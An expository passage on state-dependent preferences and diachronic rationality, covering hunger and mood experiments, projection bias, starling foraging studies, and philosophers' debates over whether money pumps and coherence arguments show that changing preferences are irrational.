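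To find out whether hunger at the time of a choice affects the choice, an experimenter has to separate it from hunger at the time of eating. In a study by the economists Geoffrey Fisher and Antonio Rangel, people bid money for snacks. Some were hungry when they bid and others were full, and they knew in advance how hungry they would be when they ate each snack, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*. *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* reports that hungry people overbid by 20 cents for a snack they would eat when full, while full people underbid by 19 cents for a snack they would eat when hungry.

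Here people's ranking of snacks against money does depend on their state when they choose, since the snack and the state in which they would eat it stay the same, but the amounts are small. A trader who sold people vouchers for these snacks while they were hungry and bought them back when they were full could make at most about 20 cents per voucher on average, a hundredth of the gap between the concertgoer's prices. Any endowment effect would reduce his profit further.

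An experiment with heroin users found a larger shift. Loewenstein and colleagues describe how Giordano and others offered patients at a clinic a choice between extra cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, a treatment for heroin addiction, to be received five days later. Some patients chose just before that day's dose and others just after it. Those who chose before valued the extra dose almost twice as highly, although both groups would be in much the same condition when they received it.

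All of these comparisons are between different people. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested the same people more than once and found that hunger made them more inclined to take a smaller reward soon instead of a larger one later, even when the reward wasn't food. A hungry person has a good reason to want food at once, but her hunger will usually have passed long before a delayed reward of another kind arrives. The result therefore suggests that her patience itself depends on her state when she chooses.

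### Office workers who changed their minds

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) recruited 200 employees of Amsterdam firms, who chose snacks a week ahead and also made a second choice. In the earlier table, expected hunger at delivery seemed to affect the advance choices more than hunger at the time of choosing did, but Read and van Leeuwen found that the difference could be due to chance.

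A week later, the experimenters let each person choose freely from all the snacks. About 70% of those who had asked for fruit now took crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar. Hunger made this more likely, with 82% switching if they were hungry at the time and between 62% and 69% if they had just had lunch. Fewer than one in ten of those who had asked for an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

Hunger cannot be the whole explanation, because people switched even when they had been equally hungry on both occasions. Someone who is hungry when she orders an apple for next week already knows how appealing a chocolate bar is to her when she is hungry. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure, as the three-day consumer with present bias does. They suggest that people are willing to demand more self-control of their future selves than of their present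 selves.

These workers resemble the concertgoer more closely than the participants in the film experiments do, because each worker made both choices. Suppose the experimenters had given each worker a voucher for a chocolate bar, then charged a cent to exchange it for a fruit voucher and another cent to exchange it back on the day. Anyone who paid both times would have ended up with the chocolate and two cents less. Read and van Leeuwen charged nothing, so we can't tell how many would have paid.

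One weakness of the experiment is that it used time of day to vary hunger. Participants chose either straight after lunch or in the late afternoon, when they may also have been more tired or bored. Some of the apparent effect of hunger may therefore come from other changes over the working day.

### Projection bias

If the office workers misjudged how they would feel a week later, they showed projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much future tastes will resemble present ones. In the model given earlier, the strength of this bias is α, the weight a person gives to her present tastes.

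The snack experiment gives a rough idea of how large α might be. Suppose that people choose correctly when their hunger is the same at choice and at delivery, and treat the percentages as if they were utilities. The true figures are then 78 for hungry people and 26 for full ones. Hungry people who were choosing for a time when they would be full gave a figure of 42. Solving

(1 − α) × 26 + α × 78 = 42

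gives α ≈ 0.31. For full people who were choosing for a time when they would be hungry, the figure was 56, which gives α ≈ 0.42. On this reading, people adjusted for between three-fifths and two-thirds or so of the change in their appetite.

Loewenstein and colleagues make the same assumption about people whose hunger matched across the two choices, but many of those people also changed their minds on the day, which casts doubt on it. Their advance orders may have reflected both what they expected to enjoy and what they thought they ought to eat.

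Better evidence of misprediction comes from asking people to guess a fact instead of stating a wish. In an experiment by Van Boven and others that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who owned a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. The experimenters then paid each side to guess the other's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both guesses fell between the guesser's own price and the true answer, just as the model implies. (They were guesses about other people, though, and people may predict themselves better.)

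Reminding someone of what she has overlooked should reduce a shift in her choices if the shift comes from misprediction, but not if it comes from a real change in values. Loewenstein and colleagues report a result of the first kind in medicine. People without a serious illness usually expect life with it to be worse than patients say it is. In one study, they rated quality of life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. Ubel and others found that healthy people's estimates moved closer to patients' reports after they had thought carefully about how people adapt. No similar test has settled whether sadness affects choices about highlighter pens through misprediction or through a real change in values.

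The model has a further implication for things that last. Suppose a tent will last for 100 days of use and gives its owner $2 worth of enjoyment on an average day, but costs $220. It is worth only $200, so she shouldn't buy it. On a glorious morning, when a day in the tent would be worth $3, she projects some of that extra enjoyment onto all 100 days. If α is 0.3, she values the tent at

100 × $2 + 0.3 × 100 × ($3 − $2) = $230

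and buys it. On a wet morning she would make the opposite mistake and undervalue it. The two errors balance out if she has only one chance to buy. But if she passes the shop every week, she can correct a decision not to buy, whereas a purchase is harder to undo. Sooner or later she will pass it on a glorious morning.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this is why shops use sales hype and mood-lifting music, and why salespeople press customers to decide at once. The gym members who overestimated their visits may also have been projecting the enthusiasm they felt on the day they joined. Laws that let buyers cancel within a few days offer some protection, because most people have cooled down by then. A full refund would also protect the concertgoer, who got only part of the price back from the box office.

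Knowing about the bias may not remove it. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone could know that she buys too much when she shops hungry and still misjudge her appetite each time. She could protect herself by eating before shopping, much as a sophisticated chooser would, even though she can't correct her judgement in the shop.

### Weather, cars and houses

Car sales provide a test outside the laboratory, because a car lasts for years and the weather on the day of purchase barely affects how useful it will be. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. They report in an earlier version, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, that the decision to buy a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car depended heavily on the weather at the time, in a way they consider inconsistent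 with standard utility theory.

The earlier version also covers four million house purchases. A swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to a house's price when the buyer agreed to buy in summer than in winter, although the buyer would have it all year.

Weather is external, so it can affect these choices only through the buyer. Sunshine might put someone in the mood for a convertible, which would be an effect of her internal state when she chooses. It might also draw her attention to the folding roof, or lead her to expect more sunny days than there will be. Busse and colleagues name present bias and salience (the pull of whatever stands out) alongside projection bias as possible causes, and sales records don't include how buyers felt. The records do show that conditions at the time of purchase affect large, real decisions, not only choices between snacks.

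The house prices are also a real example of a market price that changes when many buyers' preferences change together, and competition does not prevent this. Someone who bought a house with a pool in July and sold it in January could lose money on the pool even if every seller and estate agent had competed fairly.

### Hungry starlings

Hunger also explains some animal choices that look irrational. Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained starlings to peck at coloured keys, each delivering a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay. Feeding opportunities were a minute apart. There were two main options and two decoys, inferior options that should not have affected a bird's preference between the main ones.

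| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per minute, including the wait between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and slow | 5 | 10 seconds | 4.3 |
| Small and fast | 2 | 4 seconds | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.9 |

Some psychologists think that people and animals judge options by comparing them with whatever else is available. If so, the large decoy should make the large, slow option more attractive, because that option gives the same amount of food as the decoy in half the time. But birds that trained with the large decoy also ate more than birds that trained with the small one, so any change in their choices might have come from differences in hunger instead.

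To separate these explanations, Schuck-Paim and colleagues first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to mimic the difference in intake. The birds preferred the large, slow option more strongly when they had eaten less. The experimenters then trained two groups of six birds with both decoys at different times. One group ate only what the keys delivered, while the other received extra food so that its intake was the same with either decoy.

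In the first group, the preference for the large, slow option tended to be stronger with the small decoy (p = 0.06). We would expect this if hunger affected the choice, whereas the comparison theory predicts the opposite. These birds also appeared to violate Regularity, the rule that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more popular. They chose the small, fast option more often from three keys after training with the large decoy than from two keys after training with the small decoy. The apparent irrationality disappeared in the group with equal intake. It also disappeared in the first group when the experimenters compared two-key and three-key trials from the same training, so that the birds' intake was the same in both.

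With only six birds per group, the experiment could have missed a real effect of the decoys. Still, the case for hunger is stronger than the sample size suggests, because the hunger explanation predicted both where violations would appear and where they would not. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every such finding in animals, but they show how it might explain others. In one experiment, grey jays that had collected about 25 raisins took greater risks to reach a large reward than jays that had collected about 62. The experimenter attributed this to a bias in how the birds compared options, but the jays with fewer raisins may have needed the food more.

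The starlings ate what they chose within seconds, so their internal state was the same when they chose and when they ate. Like the diner, they could have had one fixed utility function throughout.

### A preference for food first met when hungry

In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005) trained starlings on two sources of identical food. The birds encountered one source only when they were hungry and the other only after they had eaten. When both sources took 10 seconds to deliver food, the birds strongly preferred the one they had encountered when hungry, whether or not they were hungry during the test.

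Pompilio and Kacelnik then lengthened the delay before that source gave food. The birds' preference for it weakened as the delay grew, but they did not become indifferent until the delay reached 17.5 seconds, although the other source's delay was only 10 seconds. Tests showed that they knew how long each source took. They were choosing a dominated option, since they waited longer for the same food.

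In this third kind of state dependence, an option's value depends on the animal's state when it learned about the option. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, report the same pattern in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers, and found that hunger at the time of choice had no effect on the strength of the preference. They argue that an animal assigns each option a value when first experiencing its benefits, and later only compares the remembered values. This probably works well in the wild, because food found in hard times tends to matter most for survival.

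It also complicates the decoy experiment, where each bird was on the same diet when it learned about the keys and when it chose between them. Its preference for the large, slow option could have come from hunger during training, during the test, or both. Within a session, that preference grew faster when the birds were getting less food, which suggests that current hunger did play a part. Monkeys may be more like the starlings, which relied on remembered values, since *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys' preferences appeared stable across levels of hunger.

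A trader could exploit such an animal by controlling how hungry it is when it first finds each food source. A starling that learned about his slow feeder while hungry would keep returning to it, even when it was full and a faster feeder was beside it. The trader could not money-pump the animal by later making it hungry and then feeding it, because its ranking of the food sources would stay the same.

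## Is it irrational to lose money through a change of preference?

Two people who disagree can jointly lose money to a third without either making a mistake. Suppose a wife thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 75%, and her husband thinks it is 50%. A bookmaker sells her a slip for $15 that pays $20 if it rains, and buys an identical slip from him for $10. Each of them thinks the price is fair, but the couple will be $5 poorer whatever the weather. In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen used such cases to question Dutch book arguments against people who change their beliefs over time. The bookmaker could make the same two bets with one woman who in the morning thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 75%, and by the afternoon thinks it is 50%. If a sure loss doesn't show that the couple are irrational, it doesn't by itself show that she is.

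The couple could cut out the bookmaker by betting with each other at $12, but the woman's morning and afternoon selves can't do this because they never meet. She also has to bear the combined result of both bets, while a husband and wife could keep separate accounts. These differences make her loss harder to avoid and give her more reason to regret it, but they don't show that she reasoned badly at either time.

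### One person at two times

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that for judging rationality, one person at two times is no different from two people. On this view, what someone ought to believe now does not depend directly on what she believed before, although her past can matter through the traces it has left in her mind. Her opinions about what she will believe tomorrow should influence her only as her opinions about other people's beliefs do. In 2015, Sarah Moss defended the similar position that a person's present mental states determine what it is rational for her to think and do.

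Hedden's first argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one case, a machine in New York scans and destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe from her present evidence, without settling that dispute. If a rule of rationality linked people only to their own pasts, we would first have to decide whether the original woman's past was also the duplicate's.

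His second argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. A belief someone held last week and has completely forgotten is no longer part of their perspective.

One objection is that changing one's mind for no reason seems irrational. Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything. A conference of physicists who hold the same range of views doesn't seem irrational. Hedden attributes this to the physicists having different evidence from one another, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same. He thinks any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief, so Frank must be wrong at most of his meals.

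This explanation does not extend to tastes. No evidence settles whether a concert is worth $60 or $40 to someone, so the concertgoer need not be wrong in either mood. Some arguments on the other side do not extend to tastes either. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz defends a rule that links beliefs across time. He argues that someone whose evidence deteriorates should keep the beliefs that her earlier evidence supported, partly because her beliefs would otherwise become less accurate. That reason does not apply to losing interest in a concert, which does not make a person's beliefs less accurate.

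Hedden compares a sure loss over time to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The earlier case in which the concertgoer owns one ticket and the trader offers her another has this structure if she values the second ticket as highly as the first, perhaps because she could take her sister. He again offers a ticket for $55 while she is elated, and he will offer her $45 for one when she is low, whether or not she bought his. The table gives each result's dollar value, first to her elated self and then to her low self.

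| | Sells one when low | Sells nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one while elated | 50, 30 | 65, 25 |
| Buys nothing | 45, 45 | 60, 40 |

The agent's elated self gains $5 by buying, and her low self gains $5 by selling, whatever the other does. But if both trade, each is $10 worse off than if neither had. We don't usually call the players in a prisoner's dilemma irrational for ending up in this position, and Hedden thinks we should treat successive selves the same way.

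Someone might reply that prisoners don't care about each other, while people do care about their future selves. Hedden answers that any such concern should already be part of a person's present preferences. If the elated concertgoer cares about what she will want when her mood is low, she will value a second ticket at less than $60 and may refuse it. If she still wants the ticket, a further rule against predictable losses would require her to act against everything she cares about at the time.

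Hedden (2012) also argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that theories of practical rationality should assess decisions rather than ordinary actions, and uses this claim to rebut money-pump arguments. The concertgoer decides to buy on one day and to sell on another, but never makes a single decision to do both.

### Intentions and commitments

She might still form a plan while elated and feel bound by it later. In an online essay, DiGiovanni argues that she would have no obligation to follow it. Her later self is choosing one action, not a whole sequence, and should choose the best one available from her position at that point. Merely intending to follow the plan does not bind her, but if her earlier self can bind her, for example with a contract, it should do so.

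DiGiovanni discusses Derek Parfit's case of a driver who will rescue a woman stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach the city. She would happily have set up a costly device to punish herself for not paying, so it can seem silly not to just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the woman's mother, who values her survival just as much, wouldn't burn $5 if a harmless driver demanded it once her daughter was safe. Burning the money would no longer help to save anyone.

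The essay assumes that the earlier and later selves want the same things and differ only in their evidence. If someone who still shares a plan's aims has no duty to carry it out, the concertgoer seems to have even less reason to keep a ticket for the sake of an enthusiasm she has lost.

People often carry out their plans, and DiGiovanni attributes this to what they want when the time comes. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to continue than to turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty about telling it. McClennen's resolute chooser, however, must keep to her plan even when she has no such motive left.

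### Why changing one's mind looks foolish

Even so, people who pay for a trade and then pay to reverse it look foolish. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) tries to explain this impression without assuming any rules that apply across time. He compares two imaginary game shows.

On the first show, a contestant knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in box B. A moment later she decides she would rather ski, and takes box A without the voucher.

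On the second show, she knows which of two holidays she prefers, but not which box it is in. A die roll gave it a 5/6 chance of being in box B, so she puts the voucher there. Her preferred holiday turns out to be in box A, and she takes that box.

In both cases she could have had the same holiday and $50 more. Both bets were also reasonable when she made them, provided that on the first show she thought she was at least as likely to keep her preference as to change it. Yet most people would judge her more harshly on the first show than on the second.

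Doody's explanation is that the contestant on the first show could have hidden her change of heart by taking box B. He argues that people depend on one another, and that someone whose preferences keep changing is hard to predict and makes a poor teammate. He thinks this is why we have come to want to be able to tell a flattering but believable story about ourselves. The contestant on the first show gives up a chance to tell such a story, while the contestant on the second show cannot hide that she lost her bet, whatever she does.

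On this account, the concertgoer is irrational only if she fails to do what best serves her desires at the time. By her own valuation, she gains $5 when she sells her ticket for $45. Selling is a mistake if seeming steady is worth more than $5 to her, but not otherwise.

The account is hard to test. People would probably also think a hermit foolish if he kept paying to reverse his trades, although he has nobody to impress. Doody can reply that the desire for a good story has become so deeply rooted that people have it even without an audience. He also says that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about imaginary creatures who care only about money. But the judgement that such a creature has wasted its money doesn't seem to depend on any story it might tell, because it wanted money throughout and has less than it could have had.

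### The case for being steady

Stable preferences also have practical benefits. Someone whose aims changed every hour could not finish a degree or save for a house, because each step would be useful only if she still wanted the result later. Most people therefore have a reason to want fairly stable preferences, but this does not show that everyone must have them.

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the main requirements of decision theory, including having transitive preferences and choosing what one most prefers. Theorists usually defend these as requirements of instrumental rationality, which means taking the best means to one's ends. Thoma thinks this defence relies on two different ideas of what those ends are.

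She argues that the money-pump argument fails if an agent's ends are its preferences between complete outcomes. People find the argument persuasive because they assume that the agent also has simpler desires, such as a desire for money, and that being pumped frustrates them. But an agent with such desires can avoid the loss without giving up its cyclic preferences. It could refuse a trade at the crucial moment, even though it prefers what the trader is offering, or change its preferences while the trader is there.

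An agent that wants its dispositions to stay the same over time and across situations has a reason to reject these evasions and adopt transitive preferences. Thoma concludes that, for other agents, instrumental rationality is more permissive than standard decision theory.

Her argument concerns cyclic preferences, but a similar one applies to moods. The concertgoer wants money in both moods, so by this standard she has a reason to avoid the ticket pump. She could avoid it by refusing to sell when she is low, or by never buying tickets while elated, even if she still valued the concert differently on the two days. She has reason to make her valuations steadier only if she wants to be a steadier person, or if that is the easiest way to protect herself.

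### Caring less about distant selves

Parfit thought it can be rational to care less about one's distant future. A person shares many memories, beliefs and character traits with who she will be tomorrow, but far fewer with who she will be in thirty years. If her special reason to care about her future depends partly on these connections, she may care less as they weaken.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that anyone who discounts the future in this way is exploitable. His first example is deliberately exaggerated. On Monday, Alice values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 units on Wednesday. By Tuesday, she values it at only 0.2, because a day's delay matters more to her the sooner it comes. She expects 60 units on each day and accepts two offers.

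| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After giving up 20 for 30 on Monday | 40 | 90 |
| After giving up 40 for 10 on Tuesday | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 extra units on Thursday, which she values as much as 24 units on Wednesday. On Tuesday, she values her 40 Thursday units only as much as 8 on Wednesday, so she is glad to trade them for 10. She ends up with less on both days than she started with.

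Caring in proportion to connectedness produces the same pattern because connections fade at different rates. Suppose Alice loses half of her present memories each day but only a fifth of her character traits, and that both kinds of connection count equally. After T days, the share that remains is

½ × 0.5ᵀ + ½ × 0.8ᵀ.

This is 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and 0.3185 after three. Waiting from the first day to the second therefore reduces the value of a good to 68% of what it was, while waiting from the second to the third reduces it to only 72%. The memories fade first, and the connections that remain are mostly the slow ones. (Jackson and Yariv's theorem about averaging different discount factors rests on the same arithmetic.)

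With these more moderate rates, Alice loses much less. If she gives up 20 Wednesday units on Monday and reverses the trade on Tuesday, each time at a price she then thinks is just fair, she gets back about 19.1.

Ahmed adds that foresight wouldn't help her. In the first example, as with the second ticket, this is true only if the later offer will come whatever she does. In that case she will accept both offers, because on Monday she values 50 and 50 more than the 70 and 20 she would end up with if she refused the first.

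Alice could also avoid the loss by becoming more patient, so that on Tuesday she still valued the two days as she had on Monday. Ahmed thinks this would be arbitrary, because how long she has already lived should not affect how much she cares about the future. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies that days differ. A mother will remember the day her child was born better than an ordinary day, so she may be more closely connected to the person she is the day after it. But he accepts that a person whose days were all alike would discount as Ahmed describes and could lose money.

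### Does the possibility of a loss show a fault?

Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes anyone irrational. In his example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. Someone who prefers *Hamilton* in the morning will pay a little to get that ticket instead of the other. If they prefer *In the Heights* by the afternoon, they will pay again to swap, ending up with a ticket they could have had for nothing.

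He would lose money only if someone made him this particular pair of offers. A steady preference for *In the Heights* would have protected him, but if he had faced a single choice in the morning, with no chance to swap, it would have served him worse by the preferences he has then. Pettigrew concludes that no alternative set of preferences would always do better than his.

If Alice always valued Thursday's well-being at half of Wednesday's, she would refuse both offers and keep 60 units on each day. This is better than accepting both by 18 units on her original Monday valuation and by 12 on her Tuesday one. But if she received only one offer, refusing it would leave her worse off, by 4 units on her Monday valuation if it was the Monday offer, or by 2 on her Tuesday valuation if it was the Tuesday offer. Whether a steady valuation is better for her depends on how often she receives both offers,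 and a trader who can predict or cause her changes of preference will make sure that she does.

Many philosophers read Dutch books less literally, as a sign that someone's attitudes conflict. Pettigrew replies that this adds nothing here, because we already know that the morning and afternoon preferences conflict. The question is whether it is irrational for preferences at different times to conflict.

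He does accept an argument of this general kind against incoherent beliefs. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. We can score her beliefs by how well she would do by betting on them, averaged over all the bets she might be offered. Some other set of beliefs would then score higher however tall Andi is. But the calculation requires a fixed measure of how good each payoff is, and someone whose preferences change has no single measure that applies throughout.

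This reply is strongest when the two rankings disagree about the result. It is weaker in the ticket pump and in Alice's case, where both selves agree that the final outcome is worse than the one they could have kept. Pettigrew argues that avoiding exploitation can also have drawbacks, and that having preferences that might lead someone to choose a dominated option is not the same as choosing one.

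### Choosing on behalf of every self

Even if changes of preference are not irrational, a person who foresees one has to decide which preferences to act on. *Aggregating utility across time* gives the simplest answer, that only her preferences at the time of choice matter and she should treat her future self as she would treat another agent.

Pettigrew treats the choice more like one that a person makes for a group. A member of the group couldn't complain if the decision-maker relied on her own well-informed beliefs, since everyone wants accurate ones. But a member could complain if she considered only her own values. That is why his test for nudges averages the values of all a person's selves. To choose between options, he combines that weighted average with her present beliefs:

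V(a) = Σ P(s given a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)].

Here a is an option, s is a way things might turn out, and P(s given a) is how likely she now thinks s is if she chooses a. U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of her successive selves, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. She should choose the option with the highest V.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She doesn't much value the conformity of police work, but expects she would come to value it if she joined. With three selves and his numbers, the values are as follows.

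| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If her future self has weight α, police work is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α = 2 + 16α, and conservation is worth 6, so she should join the police if α is more than 1/4. Police work is worth about 7.3 with equal weights of 1/3, but only 5.2 if her future self has a weight of 1/5.

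### Do the numbers mean the same for each self?

This calculation assumes that 18 for Aneri's future self and 6 for her present self are on the same scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide a common scale, because it doesn't fix the zero point or unit of each utility function. If the units of her police officer self were worth half as much, the 18 would become 9, and she would join only if she gave that self a weight of more than 4/7.

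One solution Pettigrew considers is the zero-one rule, which scores each self's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. The rule makes the scales comparable, but only by assuming that every self cares equally about the difference between its best and worst outcomes. In the earlier example of the unhappy parent, the problem was that she came to value every outcome far less. The zero-one rule would erase that change, because it would score her best outcome as 1 both before and after it.

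The results can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes, as Pettigrew acknowledges. Suppose a diner orders a surprise dish that is equally likely to be fish or lamb. The smell from the kitchen will make her want whichever one is cooking, without her realising it. She will then value that dish at 10 and the other at −6. If she gives all the weight to her later self and values "a surprise dish" as that self will, it is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2. If she instead considers fish and lamb separately, it is worth 10, because she will get the dish she wants in either case. A bowl of soup worth 5 is better than the surprise on the first description and worse on the second.

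Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that no further detail would matter to any of the agent's past, present or future selves. That gives 10 in this case. In practice, it requires the agent to know what her future selves will care about.

### How should someone set the weights?

Equal weights can reward people for giving up their values, even though they seem fair. Pettigrew imagines someone who could either work to make an oppressive society less oppressive or learn to approve of it. Suppose success would be worth 4 to each of her past, present and future selves, while leaving the society as it is would be worth 2 each to her past and present selves. With equal weights, she should learn to approve of the oppression if her future self would then value the unchanged society at more than 8.

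To avoid this, he suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present ones. This would also make it harder for a manipulator to win approval by inducing an extreme preference, as long as the weight fell at least as fast as the preference grew stronger.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives little practical guidance, since rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he will later want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to closer values supports the commitment. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will later prefer to give to charity. Under the same rule, she should commit to the portraits, although it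 seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her more generous future self.

Pettigrew could add a rule that favours morally better values, as Burri points out, but the result would then depend mostly on the moral judgement. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### Do the averages stay consistent?

Someone who always gives her present self the most weight will still change her mind, because a different self becomes the present one. Suppose the concertgoer gives 3/4 of the weight to her current mood and 1/4 to the other. While elated, she values a ticket at

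¾ × $60 + ¼ × $40 = $55,

and when low, at

¾ × $40 + ¼ × $60 = $45.

The gap between her valuations has fallen from $20 to $10, so a trader can take less money from her. But he can still make $8 each time her mood completes a cycle, by selling her a ticket for $54 and buying it back for $46.

The gap disappears if each self keeps the same weight whatever mood she is in. Giving her elated self two-thirds of the weight and her low self one-third would produce a constant value of about $53. Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, which would produce a value of $50, but he doubts that rationality requires them. They could leave her feeling alienated from her own choices, since she would have to give selves she barely recognises as much weight as her present self. While elated, for example, she would have to turn down a $52 ticket to a concert she longs to hear. He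 would rather let her favour her present self and accept that a trader might sometimes profit from it.

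## Do coherence arguments for expected utility apply to such agents?

According to coherence arguments, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will choose dominated outcomes in at least some situations. Philosophers who use these arguments usually conclude that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility. Some AI researchers instead use them to predict that capable artificial agents will come to do so, which requires different evidence. An agent may be irrational because a trader could money-pump it, even if it never meets such a trader, but in that case it has little reason to change.

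### What Gustafsson keeps fixed

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains an unusually complete version of the normative argument. Gustafsson takes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms one at a time and looks for a money pump against agents who violate each one. One of his premises, mentioned earlier, is that only the options still within reach bear on what to do next. Two others matter here:

- Unexploitability: an agent that knows which offers it faces does not pay for something it could have kept by walking away.
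- Preferential Invulnerability: if a combination of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, that combination is irrational everywhere.

Because of the last principle, it doesn't matter how unlikely the offers are. Gustafsson's view is that an agent cannot be rational by luck.

Gustafsson's agents have preferences that never change, and he relies on this when he answers Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prisoners do badly because they want different things, whereas the successive selves in his examples all want the same things and know what the earlier ones chose, so they should be able to avoid a loss that all of them regret. This answer does not apply to the concertgoer, because her elated and low selves disagree about the value of a ticket.

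Gustafsson also considers the objection that an agent could escape a pump by changing its preferences. He sees nothing irrational in changing them, but he thinks that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid a loss, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. The concertgoer's case is less clear, because she could escape by always valuing a ticket at $60 or always at $40, and the pump gives her no reason to think either valuation is the faulty one.

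Applying his principles to her anyway can lead her to pay unnecessarily. Suppose she is elated and owns a ticket, and knows that next week, when she is low, a trader will offer her $45 for it. Today he offers to stay away for $5. If she pays, she has a ticket worth $60 to her, less $5. If she refuses, she will sell the ticket next week and end up with $45. She pays, although she could have kept the ticket without paying by turning down both offers.

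Unexploitability implies that the concertgoer has done something irrational. Gustafsson also holds that when a series of choices is irrational, the fault must lie in one of the choices or in the agent's beliefs or preferences. Yet her payment made sense given what she would do next week, selling would make sense given what she would then want, and neither valuation seems irrational. Someone could reply that she never really had the option of keeping the ticket for free. Gustafsson rejects that reply for cyclic preferences, because only the structure of the agent's preferences makes the free option unavailable. The concertgoer lacks the free option because her preferences will change, which he accepts as rational. The simplest solution is to apply Unexploitability only to agents whose preferences stay the same, as he does in his own examples.

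### Completeness

An agent violates completeness if there are two options where it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has an apple and cannot say how it compares with an orange. If she were indifferent, charging her a cent to keep the apple would make her prefer the orange. But she prefers keeping the apple for free to paying a cent to keep it, and cannot rank either against the orange. Gustafsson calls her attitude a preferential gap because it survives such small changes.

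A trader might get her to swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the apple less a cent. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has no need to make both. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first, since going on might leave her with less than she has and could not bring her anything she prefers. This precaution makes her vulnerable to a longer series of offers:

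1. Pay one cent to keep the apple and end the matter, or go on.
2. Pay two cents to keep the apple and end the matter, or go on.
3. Swap the apple for the orange and stop, or go on.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay a cent, or keep the apple.

At the last offer, she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore end up paying a cent for an orange she could have had for free, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the orange, so she swaps. At the second offer, she is then choosing between the orange and the apple less two cents, and again she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she might therefore end up with the apple less two cents, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the apple less one cent. So she pays the cent at the first offer, although she could have kept the apple without paying by refusing every offer.

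If the argument works, it applies equally to someone who is hungry or sad, as long as the mood lasts through the four offers. It does not show that an agent needs the same ranking in every mood. The concertgoer has no gap in either mood, because she can always put a price on a ticket.

She appears to have one if we count only the preferences she holds in both moods. In both she prefers $55 to $45. But she prefers a ticket to either sum when elated, and either sum to a ticket when low, so no preference between the ticket and the money holds in both moods, even when the sum rises by $10. Her original loss, when she bought at $55 and sold at $45, has the same form as swapping the apple for the orange and back, except that she strictly preferred each trade when she made it, while the woman with the apple had no preference for or against each swap.

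### Transitivity

Agents can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between the options in each pair. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

The pump from the start of the report needs a strict cycle, so Gustafsson builds such a cycle from gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen.

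| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
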